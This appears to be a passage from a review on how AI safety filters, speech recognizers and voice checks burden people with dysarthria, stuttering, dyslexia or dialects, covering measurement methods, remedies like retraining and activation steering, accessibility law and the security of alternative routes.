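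The trial has several weaknesses. The guard models are meant to judge requests to a chatbot, not hate speech. The test cases came from templates, with only about 20 templates for the harmful cases in each language, so cases from the same template are not independent, just as clips from the same speaker are not. The researchers accounted for this by shuffling whole templates, which made the gap expected by chance about 1.7 times as large. They also have ties to Tuteliq, which sells a product of the kind their argument favors, although they did not test it. Nobody seems to have applied the protocol to dysarthria, stuttering or dyslexic spelling, but its statistics are not specific to languages.

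### The "diversity tax"

In *Beyond Word Error Rate* (March 2026), Cheng, Clemmensen and Das use the term "diversity tax" for the extra work that people with atypical or marginalized speech must do to get the same use from a speech recognizer as everyone else. Their method estimates how much each characteristic of a speaker or recording contributes to errors.

The Sample Difficulty Index predicts how hard a recording will be to transcribe. To build it, researchers ran four open recognizers on about 185,000 recordings from five collections, including TORGO and Common Voice, and scored the transcripts in six ways. They then used a regression to estimate the separate effects of background noise, recording length, age, sex, being a non-native speaker and having atypical speech. The regression also accounted for differences between recognizers and between collections, and for multiple clips from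 the same speaker. A recording's index is the sum of the effects that apply to it.

Word error rate penalizes mistaking "plastic snake" for "plastic snack" no more than mistaking "the store" for "this store". Embedding error rate, which gives a smaller penalty when the wrong word is close in meaning to the right one, penalized the first mistake ten times as heavily. The regression explained 29% of the variation in embedding error rate but only 4% of the variation in word error rate. A study that uses only word error rate may therefore miss much of the pattern.

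All four recognizers tended to make many errors on recordings of atypical speech, so switching between them would probably not help much. Recordings of women and non-native speakers tended to be easier than average to recognize. The finding about non-native speakers conflicts with most research on accents and may reflect which recordings the collections contain.

Cheng and colleagues checked the index against the recognizers' average errors and found that recordings with a higher index had more errors. They treat this as independent confirmation, but the index's weights come from a regression on errors in the same recordings, so some agreement was guaranteed. A stronger check would test the index on recordings that weren't used to set its weights.

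The method also measures a recognizer's baseline performance, not the effect of a defense, and it uses transcripts as a stand-in for the user's work. Its regression could be extended to defenses by running each recording with the defense off and on:

error = a + b × (atypical speech) + c × (defense on) + d × (atypical speech and defense on)

In the voice assistant example, a is 8, b is 17, c is 1 and d, the added burden, is 8. Adding noise, age and the other characteristics to the equation would help separate the effect of the speech from the effect of the recording.

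### What error rates leave out

Error rates can give a rough estimate of effort in the form of repeated requests. If each person in the voice assistant example makes 20 requests a day, repeats each one until it works, and has the same chance of failure on every attempt, the defense raises the typical speaker's repetitions from 1.7 to 2.0 a day and the dysarthric speaker's from 6.7 to 10.3. But real people don't keep repeating a request until it works, and they change their behavior in response to errors.

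In the study of older adults at home, the measured burden depends heavily on what researchers count. Counting every failed attempt as a separate error gives 632 errors, of which 25% were resolved. Counting a request and its retries as one problem gives 346 problems, of which 46% were resolved. In 108 of these problems the person never tried again, and in 43 the person gave up after one retry. Attempts per successful command, a common measure, leaves out both groups. Complaints are also a poor measure, because people reacted aloud to only 87 of the 632 errors.

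Changing one's speech is harder to detect, because it can look like an improvement. Senette (2026), in *Interacting with Alexa*, followed one Italian woman with Down syndrome who used the assistant at home for nine months. The share of commands she repeated after a failure fell from about 20% to under 10%, probably mostly because she learned what worked. She had trouble with "stop", which was not part of her everyday vocabulary, but could often use the Italian equivalents of "enough" or "skip". The command about notifications had no such substitute and kept failing. A company that saw only the falling repetition rate could attribute the improvement to its software.

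Users don't always adapt this way. The older adults did not make fewer errors over their four weeks, and their ways of recovering did not change. Both studies examine whole systems, and Senette's covers only one person, so they can help researchers decide what to record but can't predict the results.

Liang and Wassink asked their 215 participants what they do when a system fails to recognize their speech:

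| Response | Share |
|---|---|
| Repeat the request | 82.8% |
| Speak louder | 72.9% |
| Slow down | 71.3% |
| Change the words | 59.7% |
| Stop using the technology | 49.8% |
| Imitate the voice assistant | 26.5% |
| Ask someone else to do it | 21.9% |

The figures for speaking louder, slowing down and changing words cover only the 129 participants outside Atlanta, where the survey used a broader question. More than a third of all participants (36.7%) named physical effort as a problem, and 27.4% felt self-conscious about their speech. Some blamed themselves even though they knew the technology had not been designed for them. One responded, "I feel inadequate speaking my own first language."

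The survey has no comparison group of mainstream American English speakers, who also repeat themselves when a device mishears them. It recorded which responses people use, but not how often. It therefore shows what kinds of burden exist, but not how much greater the burden is for dialect speakers. *Designing for Harm Reduction* (2024) has the same limit. It draws on interviews and workshops with 16 multicultural users and distinguishes six kinds of harm from being misunderstood, some of which could affect anyone.

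Giving up on voice assistants may be the largest burden for people who stutter. About 42% of the people who stutter in Toyin and Apampa's survey used no voice-based AI, and a recurring complaint among those who did was that assistants stop listening during blocks, repetitions or long pauses. Testing only current users of voice assistants would miss people who have stopped using them.

Lost time is the easiest burden to measure, and even helpful software causes some. *STEAMROLLER* (2026), a system that repairs stuttered speech before passing it on, took an average of 3.8 seconds for each segment of 50 to 100 words. That delay could be worthwhile for someone the assistant would otherwise misunderstand, but tests still have to count it.

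Researchers could have people with and without atypical speech or writing complete the same tasks with a defense off and on, in random order, and record the time taken, the number of attempts, the changes in wording and the tasks abandoned. The added burden would be how much more the defense increases each measure for people with atypical speech or writing than for the others. A follow-up some weeks later could use questions from Lea and colleagues' questionnaire, which asks how often people restate requests and what keeps them from using voice assistants.

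### Should a good average excuse a failing group?

Hussein (2026), in *Voice-first generative artificial intelligence in healthcare requires end-to-end patient-safety validation*, proposes "non-compensatory safety gates" for deciding whether to release a system. These are requirements that good results elsewhere cannot offset. His example is an imagined system that follows up with Somali-speaking patients after surgery. Missing a warning sign that clinicians have defined as critical can block its release, even if its average performance is good. The proposal is untested, and Hussein does not suggest universal thresholds.

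The same rule could apply to each group of users. If a company accepted filters that wrongly block up to 5% of harmless requests, the filter in the earlier example would pass with its average of 2.5%. It would fail if the limit applied to each group, because it wrongly blocks 12% of one group's harmless requests.

Such a rule is unreliable if the test is too small. Suppose the company tests ten groups of 20 people, with one request per person, and the filter's true blocking rate is 2% for every group. There is a 46% chance that at least one group's measured rate exceeds 5% by luck, and the rule would then reject a filter that treats every group equally well. A group with a true rate of 12% would have a 29% chance of passing.

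A company could avoid wrongly passing a filter by requiring evidence that each group's true blocking rate is below the limit, instead of accepting any observed rate below it. With a limit of 5% and the usual 95% confidence, the company would need to test at least 59 people in each group, even if the filter blocked none of them. This would make the company recruit more disabled people and dialect speakers before release.

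## What lowers the burden without removing the defense?

In small tests, some remedies made a system work better for the affected group with little or no loss of protection. A harm classifier treated six varieties of English almost equally once about 1% of its training examples were in dialect. Speech recognizers trained on hundreds of hours of atypical speech make about half as many errors as untuned ones, though people with the most severe impairments still get poor transcripts. Proposals to change what happens after a filter flags someone, such as adding a second check or asking the person to confirm, are mostly untested. They also create a security problem, because attackers can use any easier route a company opens for disabled customers.

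### Retraining a harm classifier

Kim and colleagues' audit found that the filter NSFW-T over-flags AAE and Chicano English. To look for the cause, they trained DistilBERT, the small language model underlying NSFW-T, to sort their own prompts into harmful and harmless. They varied the share of training data in SAE while keeping the total amount fixed. They tested the filters on a tenth of the original prompts, which they held out of training along with every dialect version of them. They trained each filter ten times from different random starting points.

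Their main measure is worst-group accuracy, which is the filter's lowest accuracy across 12 groups (harmful and harmless prompts in each of six varieties). The table gives the average over ten runs, with the standard deviation after the ± sign. The last column is the average difference in false positive rate between the dialects and SAE.

| SAE share of training data | Training method | Worst-group accuracy | False positive gap |
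|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | Ordinary | 68.17% ± 17.30 | 11.47 points |
| 99.5% | Ordinary | 84.58% ± 19.71 | 5.24 points |
| 99.5% | Balanced sampling | 90.79% ± 16.61 | 3.00 points |
| 99.5% | Balanced sampling and worst-group training | 91.50% ± 17.23 | 2.93 points |
| 99.0% | Ordinary | 99.54% ± 0.99 | 0.12 points |
| One-sixth (all varieties equal) | Ordinary | 99.95% ± 0.14 | 0.00 points |

The filter trained only on SAE was 95% accurate on average, which hid its failures on dialect. Balanced data removed the gap between SAE and dialect. When the training data was 99.5% SAE, balanced sampling gave most of the improvement. It fills each small training batch about equally from all 12 groups, so the model sees the few dialect prompts repeatedly. Worst-group training, which also focuses the model on the group it currently handles worst, added less than a point.

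However, the results at 99.5% varied so much between runs that even the six-point gain from balanced sampling could be chance. With the same data, some runs produced a filter that treated the dialects fairly and others did not.

Kim and colleagues' results suggest that fully balanced data, which they consider practically infeasible for marginalized dialects, isn't necessary. The 1% of training data that nearly closed the gap was about 40 of roughly 4,150 prompts, spread across five dialects, and a company could pay speakers to write that many.

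The remedy did not weaken protection in this test. With balanced data, the filter caught nearly all the harmful prompts in every variety. But accuracy this high suggests the test was too easy, since NSFW-T caught only 72% of the harmful SAE prompts. The harmless prompts started as photo captions and the harmful ones came from a different collection, so the model may have learned to recognize the collections. As in the audit, GPT-5.4 wrote all the dialect prompts. The experiment covered only one classifier, and the remedy would not fix PromptGuard, the defense that made pictures drift for dialect users.

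### Steering a model that corrects dialect

A paraphrasing defense would do less harm if the paraphraser left dialect alone. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English*, which found that open models tend to prefer SAE endings even after an AAE opening, tests a remedy called activation steering. Each layer of a language model turns the text into a long list of numbers, called activations. The researchers ran 7,000 matching pairs of AAE and SAE texts through each model and averaged the differences between their activations to get a "dialect direction" for each layer. They then found the four layers that most influenced the choice of dialect. Whenever the model runs, a program adds a little of the dialect direction at those layers. The model needs no further training.

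The table shows how often each model picked the ending that matched the dialect of the opening. "Tuned" means light further training on matching endings, which was the strongest alternative the researchers tried.

| Model | AAE, unchanged | AAE, tuned | AAE, steered | SAE, unchanged | SAE, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 39.3% | 45.1% | 58.3% | 89.1% | 88.7% |
| Phi-3 | 32.6% | 42.7% | 56.9% | 79.7% | 78.2% |
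| Mistral Small 3.1 | 29.5% | 41.6% | 50.1% | 88.6% | 88.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 43.8% | 50.9% | 66.2% | 75.5% | 72.6% |
| Gemma 3 | 42.9% | 51.8% | 61.0% | 82.9% | 83.3% |
| Llama 3.1 | 41.3% | 53.7% | 65.4% | 88.6% | 87.7% |

Steering raised the AAE figure by 18 to 24 points and changed the SAE figure by at most 3. Scores on general knowledge and math tests moved by no more than 2.5 points. The clearest side effect was in Phi-3, whose perplexity on ordinary SAE text rose by 19%.

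Three native AAE speakers on the research team compared steered and unsteered continuations of 200 AAE texts without knowing which was which. They judged the steered version the better dialect match 73% of the time and the unsteered one 10% of the time. They rated 5% of the steered versions as exaggerated, compared with 35% of the unsteered ones. The lower rate of exaggeration is encouraging because simply instructing a model to match a user's dialect can increase stereotyping.

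Steered models still chose the SAE ending after an AAE opening in a third to a half of cases. Scores before steering also depend on the tweets. Gemma 3 picked the AAE ending 63% of the time in the paper's main audit but only 43% in the steering experiment, so changing the tweets moved its score about as much as steering did.

Nobody seems to have steered a paraphraser used as a defense, so how much protection steering would remove is unknown. The loss may be small, since a paraphrase in African American English would drop gibberish as readily as one in Standard American English. Steering also requires access to a model's internal values, which rules out most closed commercial models.

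### Recognizers trained on atypical speech

In tests by de Groot and colleagues, further training on dysarthric speech reduced errors far more than denoising did, but their collections of recordings were small. The Speech Accessibility Project, led by the University of Illinois, is building a much larger collection from people with Parkinson's, ALS, cerebral palsy, Down syndrome or stroke.

*The Interspeech 2025 Speech Accessibility Project Challenge* (Zheng, Phukon and colleagues, 2025) describes the project's public contest. Teams could train on 290 hours of speech from 369 people, and the organizers tested their systems on new speakers saying new sentences. The best system had a word error rate of 8.11%, against 17.82% for an untuned version of Whisper. Both figures somewhat understate the errors, because the organizers scored every recording against an intended and a verbatim transcript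 and kept the better result. The speech was also unbalanced, with about three-quarters of it coming from people with Parkinson's.

For the second contest, Nguyen, Dinh and Phan (2026) trained an NVIDIA recognizer on about 950 hours of speech from more than 1,100 people (*Fine-Tuning a Transducer for Impaired Speech*). Its character error rate was 7.81%, about half the official baseline of 15.26%. They also grouped 124 new speakers by how badly Whisper transcribed them. The table shows character error rates on sentences that were not in the training data.

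| Whisper's error rate for the speaker | Speakers | Before training | After training | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 5% | 37 | 2.4% | 1.9% | 20% |
| 5% to 15% | 38 | 5.6% | 4.0% | 27% |
| 15% to 30% | 23 | 17.0% | 10.9% | 36% |
| 30% or more | 26 | 51.9% | 30.6% | 41% |

Training helped the hardest-to-understand speakers most, but the recognizer still got nearly a third of their characters wrong. A company that tested it on sentences from the training data would miss this, because the error rate for new speakers was 2.6% on those sentences and 6.4% on others. Nguyen and colleagues also warn that several changes with no effect on the average made results worse for slow or severely affected speakers. A live version ran on ordinary processors with a delay of about 0.9 seconds and nearly the same accuracy.

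Describing a speaker's condition to a model is a poor substitute for training. *When Audio-Language Models Fail to Leverage Multimodal Context for Dysarthric Speech Recognition* (2026) reports that two models did about equally well whether the clinical description was right or wrong.

A recognizer can also learn one person's voice. In *DIY Customized Speech Recognition for a Person with Speech Disabilities*, Condado and Lobo (2026) describe how Paulo Condado, a researcher with cerebral palsy and dysarthria, used consumer hardware to train Whisper on a few hundred recordings of his own speech. On 100 new utterances, the word error rate of the largest model fell from 30% to 12%. His phone app, AVoz, recognizes what he says and repeats it in a synthetic voice. The recordings never leave his own devices, which matters because they reveal a health condition.

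This result comes from one person, and the method takes a few hours of recordings, which is a lot to ask of someone who finds speaking tiring. Artificial recordings might reduce the effort. In *Personalized Fine-Tuning with Controllable Synthetic Speech from LLM-Generated Transcripts*, Wagner, Baumann and colleagues (2025) added computer-generated dysarthric speech to the training of a system that adapts to each speaker, which cut errors by up to a further 7%.

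Training a speech recognizer on dysarthric speech can make it less accurate for other users. *Cross-Learning Fine-Tuning Strategy for Dysarthric Speech Recognition Via CDSD database* (2025) cites earlier work in which such training raised a Mandarin recognizer's character error rate on typical speech by 1.5% to 3.2%. In the same work, models tuned to individual speakers had an error rate of 7.4% on those speakers and 55.5% on a mixed group. A company could avoid both problems by keeping its general recognizer and letting each user choose a tuned one.

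Better speech recognition should reduce false alarms from any check that uses the transcript, though none of these studies measured that. It does not undo the damage a denoiser does before the recognizer receives the audio.

### Repairing stuttered speech

*STEAMROLLER*, a system from January 2026, tries to correct the transcript after recognition. A small version of Whisper transcribes the speech. Three copies of GPT-4o then each propose a corrected text, and a fourth checks whether the proposals agree, make sense and have stopped changing. If not, it gives feedback and the others try again, up to three rounds in all. The system then reads the result aloud in a cloned version of the speaker's voice.

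The researchers tested the repair system with 23 people who stutter, who each read a 150-word passage aloud. Repair lowered the word error rate from 33.5% to 22.6% for severe stuttering, from 23.5% to 16.9% for moderate and from 14.2% to 11.0% for mild. Only four participants had a severe stutter, and a larger recognizer would have left fewer errors to repair. Participants rated how well the system kept their meaning at 4.13 out of 5 on average. Seven felt that the cloned voice lacked warmth or did not fully resemble their own.

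Remedies that produce computer-generated speech, such as STEAMROLLER and AVoz, can set off another defense, because a bank's fake-voice detector could correctly flag that speech. Sending the bank the corrected text instead would avoid this, but the bank would then need another way to confirm who the caller is.

### What people who stutter and their clinicians want

Toyin and colleagues' April 2026 survey covered 40 adults who stutter and 30 speech-language pathologists. The people who stutter mainly wanted voice assistants to wait. One said that current assistants "stop listening when you start stuttering". Apple's test of an endpointer that waits longer before deciding a speaker has finished suggests this request is easy to meet.

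People who stutter preferred transcripts of what they intended to say, while the clinicians preferred verbatim ones, so a system that deletes repetitions should also keep the original.

Among respondents with a clear preference, about 65% of people who stutter and 80% of clinicians wanted software that marks when a stutter occurs, not only whether one does. Every clinician said it was at least moderately important to understand why a model flags something. Of the clinicians, 63% were open to using AI tools, but only 20% thought their field was ready for them. They also wanted researchers to involve them from the planning stage. Toyin and colleagues reviewed 228 papers on technology for stuttered speech and found that fewer than 20% reported any such collaboration.

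The survey went out through clinicians' networks, and most respondents who stutter described their stutter as mild to moderate, so it provides little evidence about people with severe stutters or those who avoid therapy. Neither questionnaire had a section on fraud or security checks.

### What should happen after a flag?

Jain and colleagues suggest paraphrasing only the requests that a detector flags, so that a false alarm lowers the quality of the answer somewhat instead of blocking it. Suppose a perplexity filter flags 12% of dyslexic writers' harmless requests and 2% of everyone else's, and paraphrasing spoils one flagged request in ten. Paraphrasing flagged requests instead of blocking them would reduce the share of harmless requests that fail from 12% to 1.2% for dyslexic writers and from 2% to 0.2% for everyone else. The gap between the two groups would shrink from 10 percentage points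 to 1.

These figures are invented, but Jain and colleagues' tests on gibberish attacks suggest that little protection is lost if the main model reliably refuses harmful requests. The loss could be large for attacks in readable English, which still work after paraphrasing, so those need a different second check. Anthropic already passes many flagged requests to a less capable model instead of rejecting them.

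**Keeping the original.** Since recent recognizers do better without a denoiser, a company could use the denoised audio only to detect when someone is speaking and give the recognizer the original audio. This should not weaken protection if the denoiser is there to remove background noise. If it is there to destroy a hidden attack, the attack would still reach the recognizer. Giving the main model both a request and its paraphrase creates the same problem. In those cases, the system could still show the user both versions. In STEAMROLLER's interviews with 16 people who stutter, about a third asked for this kind of comparison.

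Asking the user to confirm an action would catch a fluent but wrong transcript before it does harm. Confirming takes effort every time, so it makes most sense before actions that are hard to undo, such as a bank transfer. A button is easier than a spoken "yes" for someone with dysarthria, and reading the text aloud would help people with dyslexia who might not notice an error on the screen. Confirmation won't stop a malicious user, but it can stop an instruction hidden in an email, because the user can reject an action they never wanted. No study seems to have measured these effects for people with atypical speech or writing.

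Letting people type instead of speak avoids speech recognition altogether, but typing doesn't suit everyone who has dysarthria. Cerebral palsy also affects Condado's hands, so he types slowly, and he rarely types during conversations because most people won't wait. A text option with a short time limit would cut him off, much as an endpointer that stops listening too soon cuts off someone who stutters.

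**A human** can ask questions and use context, but may understand no better than the software. *Personalized Automatic Speech Recognition for a Dysarthric and Tracheostomic Speaker* (2026) describes a listening test with one Czech speaker. Eight people who did not know the speaker transcribed short recordings with an average character error rate of 118%. Four of the speaker's own assistants averaged 71%. The listeners had no context and could not ask the speaker to repeat anything, so a real call might go better. A call center that falls back on a human should still give the agent extra time and a way to switch to text.

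### Do accessibility laws apply?

The European Accessibility Act probably applies to some of these filters. Since June 2025 it has covered services including consumer banking and online shopping, but it exempts service companies with fewer than ten employees and a turnover or balance sheet of at most €2 million. Banks must provide identification and security that disabled people can perceive, operate and understand. Where the Act's specific requirements do not cover a function, a service that requires vocal input must offer at least one way to use it without speaking. A bank whose only telephone check is a fake-voice detector would therefore have trouble complying. The Act does not mention chatbots by name, and it excuses companies from changes that would impose a disproportionate burden.

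In the United States, the rules under the Americans with Disabilities Act, in eCFR's *Title 28*, bar businesses open to the public from using eligibility criteria that "screen out or tend to screen out" disabled people, unless the criteria are necessary. The statute, in govinfo's *Title 42*, contains the same phrase. Safety requirements must be based on actual risks, not speculation or stereotypes. On a plain reading, these limits apply to a filter that regularly rejects callers with dysarthria, and the business would have to show that no less exclusionary option would work. Courts may read the law differently, and they have disagreed about whether it covers businesses that exist only online. The rules also require automated phone systems to work with text telephones and relay services, but they do not mention callers who use their own voice and get a bad transcript. Neither the statute nor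 the rules treat an accent or a dialect as a disability.

### Could attackers use the easier route?

Attackers will choose the weakest route. If a bank's voice check stops 95% of impostors and its alternative for disabled customers stops 70%, the bank effectively stops only 70%, however few customers use the alternative. Similarly, if a company raised a filter's threshold only for text in African American English (AAE), attackers could write in AAE to get the higher threshold.

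A good reason to prefer remedies that make the defense more accurate, such as a retrained classifier or a better recognizer, is that they open no special route for attackers, because everyone faces the same check. A special route is also less of a concern when its check is as strong as the one it replaces. For example, a code sent to the customer's registered phone does not depend on voice, so a cloned voice would not help an attacker, although having the phone would. An endpointer that waits longer before deciding that a speaker has finished poses no obvious security risk, because it only delays the system's response.

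The risk of abuse is greatest when anyone can request a weaker check. Requiring proof of disability would make abuse harder, but it would burden the people the weaker check is meant to help, many of whom have no recent diagnosis to show. US rules on ticket sales offer a compromise. A venue may not ask for a doctor's note before it sells a wheelchair space, but it may ask whether the buyer needs the space, and it may investigate when it has good cause to suspect fraud. A company could likewise offer longer pauses or a different speech recognizer to anyone who asks, and investigate accounts that show signs of misuse.

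The comparison with wheelchair spaces works when the stakes are low. Someone who lies about needing a wheelchair space takes one seat, but someone who gets past a bank's identity check can empty an account before anyone investigates. For transfers, the alternative has to be as strong from the start as the check it replaces, and the bank should test it both against attackers and with disabled customers.
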